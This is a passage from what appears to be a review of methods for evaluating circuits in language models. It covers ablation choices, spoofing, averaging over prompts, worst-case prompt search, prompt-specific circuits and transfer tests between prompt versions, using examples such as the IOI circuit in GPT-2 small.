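To estimate how much of the damage comes from spoofing, Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI prompts. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as random resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods delete all the component's information about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute all the damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. Optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as replacing the component's output with its value on a matched prompt. It also ranked the components in nearly the same order as matched prompts did (rank correlation 0.91, compared with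 about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation).

Spoofing biases the two common kinds of test in opposite directions. It makes a head look more important than it is when a researcher ablates only that head, and it lowers a circuit's score when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit.

Optimal ablation reduces both errors, but the researcher has to find the constant by training, usually starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step. The component may never produce the resulting value on a real prompt. The best constant also depends on the prompts. If the right answer were nearly always the first name, the constant could encode "first name" and make a head that works out the answer look dispensable. Using matched prompts instead requires someone to design them for each task. Each replacement also comes from a prompt that resembles the original, so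 it may still contain useful information about the original.

Another check is to disturb the network by the same amount in a meaningless way. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for a family of image classifiers. They calculated the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, shuffled the numbers in that change, and added the shuffled version to the output instead. In the smallest model, ablating the block that looked most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while ten shuffled versions lowered it by an average of 1.29. Any disturbance of that size at that block does about as much harm, so the block's high rank is weak evidence of what it computes.

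The method can detect real contributions. In another image classifier, ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled changes of the same size. Even in the first model, ablating all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes that kept the blocks' disturbances aligned with each other lowered it by 7.8. So the blocks' content matters, but ablating them one at a time mostly fails to show it.

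### Six choices behind one percentage

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in tests of circuits.

| Choice | Some of the options | In the original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, or single neurons | Heads |
| Type of part | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled output or noise | Mean |
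| Token positions | Treat all alike, or follow the positions in the circuit | Follow the circuit |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to a corrupted one | Remove |
| What to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The direction of the test, for example, can affect the result. If a researcher runs a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's original outputs, components outside the circuit can pick up the restored information and pass it on. Running the original prompt and replacing everything outside the circuit's edges blocks those other routes.

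Miller and colleagues then repeated the IOI test with different settings. When they ablated edges instead of nodes, the circuit recovered a substantially larger share of the logit difference. With the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%. Node ablation leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those the proposed circuit doesn't contain. Edge ablation removes these extra connections, so it is closer to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The result is worrying because this more exact version of the circuit typically produces a larger logit difference than the full model.

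Using resampled outputs instead of means lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. Treating all token positions alike also consistently lowered it.

The score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the reference mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. A little algebra suggests why the number matters. Suppose that the test prompt and $n$ reference prompts come independently from the same distribution, and that $v$ has variance $V$. The average of the $n$ outputs still contains some of their individual quirks, so the expected squared change in the component's output is

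$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Random resampling corresponds to $n = 1$ and gives $2V$. Seven prompts give about $1.14V$, and a very large reference set gives $V$, so a mean over a few prompts falls between resampling and a precise mean. The IOI test doesn't quite meet the formula's assumptions, because its reference prompts differ from its test prompts. Still, its score was lower with resampling and higher with larger reference sets, which is consistent with the formula.

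Another circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions in a small model, was similarly sensitive. It did significantly better under edge ablation with means than with resampled outputs. Miller and colleagues note that the researchers who found the circuit, who had resampled nodes, might have trusted it much less if they had resampled edges, or more if they had used means on edges.

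Researchers can avoid some of this variation by matching the test to the proposed circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges if the circuit consists of edges, and testing specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. Scores from tests that don't match the circuit shouldn't count against it. The right replacement value and reference distribution still depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

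### Two correct circuits for one program

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so a disagreement between two tests is hard to resolve. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied tiny models whose weights came from compiling a program instead of from training. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of the characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

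The model has two layers with one attention head each. One edge runs directly from the input to the head in the second layer. The program uses this edge only for each token's position in the sequence. The positions are the same whatever the characters are, so this information is part of $c$.

The edge seems unnecessary when its value is resampled from another input, because the position information stays the same, but it seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information and makes the model fail. Both results are correct, and we understand every component of the model. The disagreement is about whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

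Overlooking this made some search algorithms look worse than they were. The 2023 paper *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three algorithms on compiled models. It counted the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but the algorithms searched by resampling, and they did not fully recover it. Miller and colleagues changed the target to the circuit needed under resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to test edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

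They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task, so a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if that behavior is taken as given.

The reference distribution matters at least as much as the choice this advice presents, between zero and the mean. In ordinary text, the next word is usually not a name. Replacing a component's output with its mean over ordinary text would therefore also remove most of the signal that a name comes next, without forcing the output to zero.

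### Findings that survive a change of method

Several studies from 2026 found that circuit results change less with the replacement values than one might expect from the IOI scores. This matters because circuit research could establish very little if every finding changed with those values.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied models trained on protein sequences, which are chains of amino acids. Many proteins contain the same segment twice. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model predicted it with the help of the other copy. To find the circuit in a model called ESM-3, they corrupted the other copy in four ways:

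- replacing every amino acid with a biochemically similar one
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones
- shuffling their order
- hiding them all

Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits. The other three methods recovered most of the same components and some extra ones. The extra components were apparently not needed, because the small circuits stayed about as faithful when the researchers tested them with the other corruptions. This check matters because a similar amino acid preserves much of the biochemistry, so this replacement could hide components that respond only to biochemical type.

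The set of individual neurons changed somewhat more. About 83% of the neurons found with similar amino acids were found again with shuffling. Among those that responded to biological categories, about 74% were found again. Some of this turnover was probably unrelated to the corruption, since across five runs with the same corruption but different samples of proteins, only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any run appeared in at least four.

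The other example concerns the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when someone disables the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ablating each head, then removed the three name movers and measured each effect again. They ranked the heads by the increase. The table compares this ranking with an ordinary one based on the first measurement alone. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

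| Replacement | Ordinary ranking | Ranking by increase |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random noise with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The ordinary ranking depends noticeably on the method, but the ranking by increase hardly does. This is probably because Gong and colleagues used the same replacement for a head in both measurements, so damage from the replacement itself would partly cancel in the comparison.

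Kousar and Zia likewise found that mean and resample ablation ranked the 12 blocks of their smallest image classifier almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none. They attribute this to the disturbance from resampling, which is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as that from mean ablation. This is consistent with the factor of $2V$ above.

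These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues' findings because the order of the components can stay the same while the amount of damage changes. All four protein corruptions also removed the same information, the second copy of the segment. Gong and colleagues changed the replacement rule, but every value other than zero came from the same 96 IOI prompts. Neither study tested what happens when one method removes a signal that another leaves in place, as happened with the position information in X-Proportion. We should expect rankings to be fairly stable when the methods remove the same information, and circuits to change when they remove different information.

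### Matching the replacement to the question

Researchers can choose replacement values more easily if they first write down which conditions they will treat as given when studying the circuit. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the appropriate values depend on the question they are asking.

| Question | Source of replacement values | What the ablated components still supply |
|---|---|---|
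| How does the model choose between the two names? | Three-name prompts from the same template | The grammar, and the fact that a name comes next |
| How does it detect which of the two names has repeated? | The same prompt with the other person giving | Also the two names, and the fact that one of them repeats |
| How does it know that a name comes next? | Ordinary text | Whatever is common to most text |
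| Can the circuit do the task with no help at all? | Zero | Nothing |

The test in the last row is rarely fair, since a circuit might fail only because it lacks the offsets that the rest of the network usually supplies.

Every prompt in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark comes with one or more fixed altered versions, so that all methods face the same task. For multiple-choice questions, some versions change the letters that label the answers and others change the order of the answers. Changing only the letters keeps the right answer in the same position, so it could not reveal a component that carries only information about that position.

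Researchers should also record how they built the reference distribution, including the number of prompts and whether they averaged within templates. When Kousar and Zia tested their model on larger images and computed new means from those images, real ablation did 0.23 percentage points more damage than shuffled changes of the same size. When they reused the means from the smaller images, the difference disappeared. The effect was small, but anyone who had reused the old means without recording it could not have discovered the mistake.

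The most useful precaution is to repeat the test with a second reference distribution that removes something the first one leaves in place. Researchers should choose both before they see any scores, and report both results. Suppose an IOI circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 with averages from three-name prompts. If it also scores 0.9 with averages from ordinary text, it doesn't need the rest of the network to supply the form of the sentence. If it scores only 0.4, the first result still holds for the narrower question. The lower score may mean that components outside the circuit were supplying something it needs, or that averages from ordinary text disrupt the later layers. Optimal ablation on the IOI prompts can't distinguish these explanations, because its constants could supply the missing information. A better test is to restore the components outside the circuit a few at a time and see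 which ones raise the score.

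## Looking at prompts one by one instead of averaging

Nearly every faithfulness score in circuit research is an average over a set of prompts, and so is the score that a search algorithm uses to decide whether a connection belongs in a circuit. Researchers therefore describe the network in much more detail than its inputs. Rai and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, which a search algorithm has to score separately. Researchers usually group the several hundred prompts it uses under one task name, such as "IOI", and average over them.

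Averaging over prompts produces the imbalance that Wimsatt described, with fine detail inside the system and a rough summary of its environment. It resembles focused observation, in which researchers fail to record the environment, but it is easier to correct. A biologist who never recorded the temperature can't recover it, whereas a circuit researcher still has every prompt, and the algorithm scores each edge on each prompt before averaging.

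### How averaging produces one circuit

Write $s(e, x)$ for the score that the search algorithm gives edge $e$ on prompt $x$. With $n$ prompts, the algorithm ranks the edges by

$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e, x_i)$$

and keeps the ones at the top.

Suppose the prompts fall into two groups that the model processes differently. Edge A scores 1 on every prompt in group 1 and 0 on every prompt in group 2. Edge B does the reverse, and edge C scores 0.4 on all of them. The researcher doesn't know about the groups and keeps the two best edges.

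| Share of prompts in group 1 | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | A and C |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A and C |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A and B |
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | B and C |

With an even mix, the algorithm returns A and B, which the model never uses together, and drops C, the only edge it uses on every prompt. When 80% of the prompts are in group 1, the algorithm returns the same circuit as for group 1 alone and drops the main edge for group 2. As in Lewontin's analysis of variance, the result depends on the mix, although the network is the same in every row.

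The averages don't show that anything is wrong, because a uniform set of prompts on which A and B both scored 0.5 every time would give the same ranking as the even mix. The standard deviation differs, at 0 for the uniform set and 0.5 for the mix, but the algorithm doesn't use it. Averaging can even hide an edge completely, since an edge that raises the right answer's score by 0.6 in one group and lowers it by 0.6 in the other has an average effect of zero.

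### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by mixing prompts from two tasks. They combined 300 prompts for simple addition, such as "10 + 50 =", with 300 for entity binding, in which the model has to remember what goes with what. For example, a prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then leave the model to finish a sentence about what box D contains. They ran an ordinary circuit search on the mixed prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. For comparison, they did the same with 600 prompts from one task at a time.

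| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are nearly useless for each other's task, which suggests that the model does the two tasks in different ways. Yet the circuit from the mixture does well on both, and it contains no more edges than the others. (Its higher score on entity binding probably means little, because choosing different test prompts can shift the model's scores on that task by about ten points.)

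Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. So the search mostly combined the two circuits rather than finding a general mechanism behind both tasks.

High faithfulness can't rule this out because the test only measures whether the circuit's edges are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. If one set of edges is enough for addition and another is enough for entity binding, the two sets together will usually be enough for both. The entity-binding edges just aren't needed on an addition prompt. The entire network has a faithfulness of 1 on every task, but that doesn't show that it has only one mechanism. A limit on the circuit's size might have prevented the search from including both sets, but 5% of the edges left enough room for them.

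Using the same search method, Rai and colleagues found the same result in all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tried. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, while a circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. With only 30% IOI prompts in the mixture, the circuit reached 88% of the IOI faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone, and with 40% it matched that circuit.

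A less accurate search method that needs less compute produced the effect in seven of nine pairs. One exception was addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only addition. A mixed set of prompts can therefore give a mixed circuit or one that neglects part of the set, as in the toy example.

The experiment shows that the standard procedure could miss two mechanisms if they were present, even if no researcher would combine addition with boxes and keys and call it a task. It tests the procedure on a known mixture, much as a chemist tests a method on a sample with a known contaminant. It doesn't show whether ordinary tasks contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues approach that question by trying circuits on different versions of the same task.

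### What an average score leaves out

Averaging also affects how researchers judge a circuit after they find it. Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit on individual prompts and found that the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit scored consistently higher when the giver's name came first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than when the recipient's did.

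A circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference on average might recover 87% on every prompt, or 50% on some and 120% on others. In the second case, the errors partly cancel, so the circuit looks more accurate on average than it is on any single prompt. Miller and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good mean.

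Some of their scores reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are less alarming than they look, because the score divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, and the model's is sometimes close to zero. Suppose that three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Percentage recovered | Circuit minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% | −1.0 |
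| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2,000% | +1.9 |

Dividing the average of the circuit's column by the average of the model's gives 99%. Averaging the three percentages gives 717%. The last column shows that the circuit falls a quarter short on two prompts and greatly overshoots on the third, which you can't tell from either of these figures. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation for their 87%, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures with the second.

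### Searching for the worst prompts

Researchers can also look at the prompts on which a circuit does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits: the IOI circuit, the circuit for documenting Python functions, and the circuit for a "greater-than" task. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", and any two-digit number above 94 is acceptable.

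They compared each circuit's next-token probabilities with the full model's on a million pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a replacement prompt. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model were certain of the next token, a divergence of $D$ would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of $e^{-D}$. The table shows the results for replacement prompts that matched the originals in the same way as in the datasets used to find and test the circuits.

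| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

For IOI, the mean corresponds to the circuit giving the model's word a probability of about 55%, and the largest value to about 0.015%. The prompts where the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob enjoy themselves at a house, and the last sentence begins "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 small favours "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favours "Jacob". In all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for IOI, the model's first choice was right and the circuit's was the giver's own name. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which the circuit is right and the model is wrong, so the two sets of failures need different explanations.

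In a harsher version of the test, where the replacement prompt could also have a different place and object, the mean divergence for IOI rose to 5.15. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this version because places and objects play no part in choosing the name in Wang and colleagues' explanation. They noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active when romantic objects appear.

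The evidence for the romance explanation is weak. The ten worst cases come from only six prompts, and four of the ten involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a typically female name, while the replacement prompt contains only typically male ones, so the model may be using the names' gender. A broader breakdown by object showed high divergences for kisses and necklaces, but also for some other objects and some combinations of object and place. Separating the two explanations would require varying the object and the names' gender independently.

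A large divergence doesn't always mean a circuit has failed. In the harsher test, the greater-than circuit did worst when the original year was late in the century and the replacement year was early, for example 1694 and 1601. Very few numbers are acceptable after 94 and almost all are acceptable after 01, so the probabilities should differ most there. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's first choice matched the model's.

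This kind of search needs many more prompts than computing an average. If a circuit fails on one prompt in a thousand, a researcher has to test about 3,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts are needed to put an upper limit on a percentile. To be 95% sure of a limit on the 99th percentile, a researcher can test 1,049 prompts and take the value at the 99.5th percentile of the results. For the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a smaller margin between the two percentiles, the number is 31,236. These limits hold only for prompts from the same source, and random sampling can't put a limit on the single worst prompt.

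### Tracing one prompt at a time

The methods so far score individual prompts against a circuit found by averaging. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead find a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, runs the model once on the prompt, without a corrupted version or a reference distribution. It works by identifying why each attention head attended to the token it did.

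Let $x_d$ be the residual stream at the token where a head acts, such as the final "to", and $x_s$ the stream at a token it attends to, such as "Mary". Before the model converts scores into weights, the head's score for this pair is, apart from some technical adjustments,

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s),$$

where $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix that comes from the head's weights. The right-hand side splits the matrix into separate channels. Channel $k$ matches a direction $u_k$ at "to" with a direction $v_k$ at "Mary", and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. Since $x_d$ is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the score splits exactly into small pieces, each belonging to one component and one channel. The method then proceeds as follows:

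1. Start with the components that directly affect the score of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, rank the pieces by how much they contribute to the attention weight.
3. Subtract the pieces in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight that each token would get if the head attended to all of them equally.
4. Record the subtracted pieces as edges, and repeat the process for the heads that produced them.

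ACC++ does not require choosing replacement prompts, but it still uses a replacement value, because subtracting a piece is the same as setting it to zero, although only in the calculation of one head's attention.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts that used 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They kept the prompts that the model got right, measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped, and grouped similar circuits together. They counted an edge as shared only if it used the same channel in both circuits.

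In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to whether the recipient or the giver came first. Wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. A researcher who looked only at GPT-2 small might wrongly conclude that name order is what matters for IOI circuits in general.

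The split in GPT-2 is partly a difference in the signals that one of the name mover heads receives. This head copies the right name in both orders, but its input signals in one order point in roughly the opposite direction from those in the other. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". That label can't apply when the recipient comes first, and the head then relies on more general cues about repeated structures.

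This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads convey a name's position more strongly than the name itself. It may also explain why the IOI circuit's faithfulness depends on name order, though nobody has tested that link. The labels, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive, are weaker evidence than the grouping because a language model wrote them after reading passages in which each signal was strong.

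The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, and its threshold is a rule of thumb. The grouping may also depend on the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, which used a different search algorithm, found that wording changed the circuits in GPT-2 small as well as in Pythia.

### Same heads, different signals

How much circuits vary between prompts depends on what researchers count as part of a circuit. Franco and colleagues also traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The models reused many of the same heads across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. Comparing only the heads would have made the circuits look more alike.

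Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar pattern across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were highly consistent within most tasks. This is the best available evidence for averaging, since combining prompts that all give the same circuit loses little. But these circuits were also nearly the same for different tasks, and disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as disabling the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it.

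When the parts of a circuit are as large as attention heads, consistency between prompts is weak evidence of a single mechanism. Two prompts may share nearly all their heads because the model uses those heads for almost everything. Averaging over prompts may do little harm if a researcher only wants a list of heads that matter for IOI. It is riskier if the researcher wants to know what the heads compute, since one head can take part in different computations on different prompts.

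### Grouping prompts before the search

Between one circuit for all prompts and one for each lies the option of a circuit for each group of similar prompts. Rai and colleagues call their version data-driven circuit discovery. It changes the usual procedure only by sorting the prompts first:

1. Score every edge on every prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. Mark those edges 1 and all others 0.
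3. Compress each prompt's long list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to put prompts with similar numbers into the same group.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group separately.

The algorithm receives no task labels, but in all three models it sorted prompts from mixtures of two to four tasks into single-task groups. For GPT-2 small, it formed four groups of IOI prompts and three groups of repeated sequences. The circuits from the IOI groups had near-zero faithfulness on almost all of the sequence prompts, and vice versa.

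Rai and colleagues also divided the same prompts into random groups of the same sizes. This control is important because any division produces several circuits, and people can find patterns in almost any set of differences. The random groups contained prompts from both tasks, and their circuits were faithful to both, like the mixed circuits in the earlier experiment.

Within a single task, the method was less successful. Rai and colleagues had identified seven pairs of prompt types, such as IOI with names and IOI with letters ("Person X and Person Y"), in which each type's own circuit worked better on it than the other type's circuit did. The clustering largely separated the two types in all seven pairs. But the resulting circuits were clearly specialised in only four pairs, and circuits from random groups were somewhat specialised in two. For prompt types with smaller differences, the clusters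 were not consistently better than random groups.

The method ignored at least one irrelevant difference between prompts. Entity-binding prompts that separated items with commas and those that used full stops ended up in the same groups in equal numbers, so the method doesn't simply sort prompts by appearance. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about the model, to check by other means.

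### How finely to divide the prompts

Smaller groups leave fewer prompts for each search. In the largest mixture, about 600 prompts went into 11 groups of roughly 55 each. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so edge scores from 55 prompts are about 3.3 times as noisy as scores from 600. Llama has around a million edges, and with noisier scores, more of the irrelevant ones will rank near the top by chance. The researcher may then mistake chance differences between two groups' circuits for differences in mechanism.

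Choosing the number of groups is also difficult. For the mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues used a statistical rule that compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly random points would. Within single tasks, the rule typically produced about ten groups when there were only two or three types of prompt. They therefore set the number of groups to the number of types, which they knew because they had written the prompts. Someone studying an unfamiliar task wouldn't know how many types there were, so the results within tasks are better than a researcher should expect in practice.

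Having several circuits also makes it easy to overstate how well they work. Suppose two circuits score 0.6 and 0.8 on one prompt, and 0.8 and 0.6 on another. Each circuit averages 0.7, but a researcher who counts only the better score on each prompt will report 0.8. The gain comes entirely from choosing the circuit after seeing the scores, and random groups produce it too. Rai and colleagues use this best-of-several score only to check that the circuits together cover all the prompts.

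The extreme case is a circuit for one prompt, where no averaging reduces the noise. It may accurately describe what the model did on that prompt, but an edge in it could reflect the task, the choice of names or incidental wording. Franco and colleagues could tell these apart only by comparing many such circuits. Biologists face the same trade-off when they divide a fixed number of animals among several laboratories, but a circuit researcher who uses templates can generate more prompts.

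A first step that takes less computation is to keep the individual scores the search has already produced. For 600 prompts and a million edges, that is 600 million numbers, or about 2.4 gigabytes. The researcher can then check whether each edge in the circuit has a high average because it matters a little on every prompt or a lot on a few. The researcher can just as easily sort the prompts by faithfulness to see whether the worst ones share a name order, an object or a wording. If there are enough features to compare, some will correlate with the failures by chance, so the researcher should test any pattern on newly generated prompts before dividing the task in two.

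## Testing a circuit on other prompts and reading the result

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, it should also work on prompts that the researcher did not use to find it. New prompts from the same templates share everything the templates hold constant, so a transfer test uses prompts that differ in a chosen respect. The researcher finds one circuit on each version of the task, then measures how well each works on the other version's prompts. The scores can be hard to interpret, because two circuits can perform the same function with different edges, or share many edges and still fail on each other's prompts.

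### Exchanging two circuits

Rai and colleagues used a procedure that works with any search algorithm:

1. Choose one property of the prompts and write two versions of the task that differ in it.
2. Find a circuit on each version separately, with the same algorithm and the same number of edges. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts per version and kept the top 5% of edges.
3. Measure the faithfulness of both circuits on new prompts from both versions (200 of each).
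4. On each version's prompts, compare the "home" circuit, found on that version, with the "visiting" circuit, found on the other.
5. Check whether the visiting circuit's loss is larger than chance variation in the scores.

For example, GPT-2 small gave these scores for IOI with names and IOI with letters ("Person X"):

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on prompts with names | Faithfulness on prompts with letters |
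|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The comparison runs down each column. On prompts with names, the visiting circuit scores 0.13 less than the home circuit, and on prompts with letters it scores 0.27 less. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit from version $i$ on the prompts of version $j$, then

$$\text{loss} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

The names circuit's score drops by only 0.17 along its row, from names to letters, but this difference is not a reliable measure of how much worse the circuit works on letters. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit, and that gap differs between the two sets of prompts.

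To estimate chance variation, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples from the same 200 test prompts, with repeats allowed, and scored the home circuit on both. They did this 2,000 times and used the difference in score that only 5% of the pairs exceeded as the "noise floor". It was typically 5.6 percentage points, but ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors. In the example above, the larger floor was 4.0 points, so both transfers counted as failures.

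The floor covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test prompts. It leaves out variation from the search itself, which would find a somewhat different circuit if repeated on new prompts from the same version.

### 136 pairs of prompt versions

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They excluded combinations that a model could not do and one pair whose scores were too unstable, which left 136 pairs to compare.

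| Task | Transferred both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, but 101 of the 136 pairs came from the entity binding task, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Among the other 35, 15 transferred both ways. None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small did, not even the pair that differed only in whether the giver or the recipient came first.

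The clearest example of a circuit that depends on the prompts used to find it is one for entity binding in Qwen. Each prompt put eight objects in eight boxes and had the model name the object in one of them. The circuit Rai and colleagues found on prompts about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The circuit found on prompts about the eighth object scored 0.93 on those prompts. A researcher who used only prompts about the first object would have reported an excellent circuit for entity binding without learning that it mostly fails on the eighth.

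That failure was in one direction only, since the circuit for the eighth object did work on prompts about the first. One circuit may contain everything the other needs and something more. This plausibly happened when Rai and colleagues clustered a mixture of sums in Llama. The circuit from the group with three numbers also worked on sums with two, while the circuit from the group with two numbers worked only on sums with two. One-way transfer can also occur when two mechanisms partly overlap.

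Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed both ways as their best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each of the three models, compare prompts with names to prompts with letters. But the prompts with letters also end in "Person" instead of "to" and contain the word "Person" four times. Three other pairs compare the last object in the list with an earlier one. The seventh, in Llama, compares IOI prompts about three people with prompts that have an extra sentence.

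The seven failures are not equally convincing. On Qwen prompts about the third object, the home circuit scored 1.08 and the visiting circuit from the eighth object scored 0.96. This counts as a failure because the visiting circuit scored 12 points lower, even though it is closer to the full model's score of 1. The same rule would pass a visiting circuit that scored far above 1, as the IOI circuit did when a second name repeated. Comparing each score's distance from 1 would avoid both problems.

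Edge overlap (the edges two circuits share, divided by all the edges in either) did not predict well whether circuits worked on each other's prompts. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one way and 0.45 for neither. Two random sets of the same size would overlap by only 0.026, so even circuits that failed on each other's prompts shared far more edges than expected by chance.

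### Templates with almost no shared edges

Changing the template can produce much larger differences in edges than these. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports an extreme case from subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to follow a singular or plural noun with the right verb form. The researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. The circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. The paper concludes that different templates activate different circuits, and proposes defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit.

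The paper also describes swapping two of those circuits to see whether each would work on the other's prompt. The two circuits shared 13% of their edges. One was for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and", which needs a plural verb, and the other was for "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular one, as in "the teachers the parent likes". The table gives the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

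| Prompt | Full model | Home circuit | Visiting circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Teachers | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

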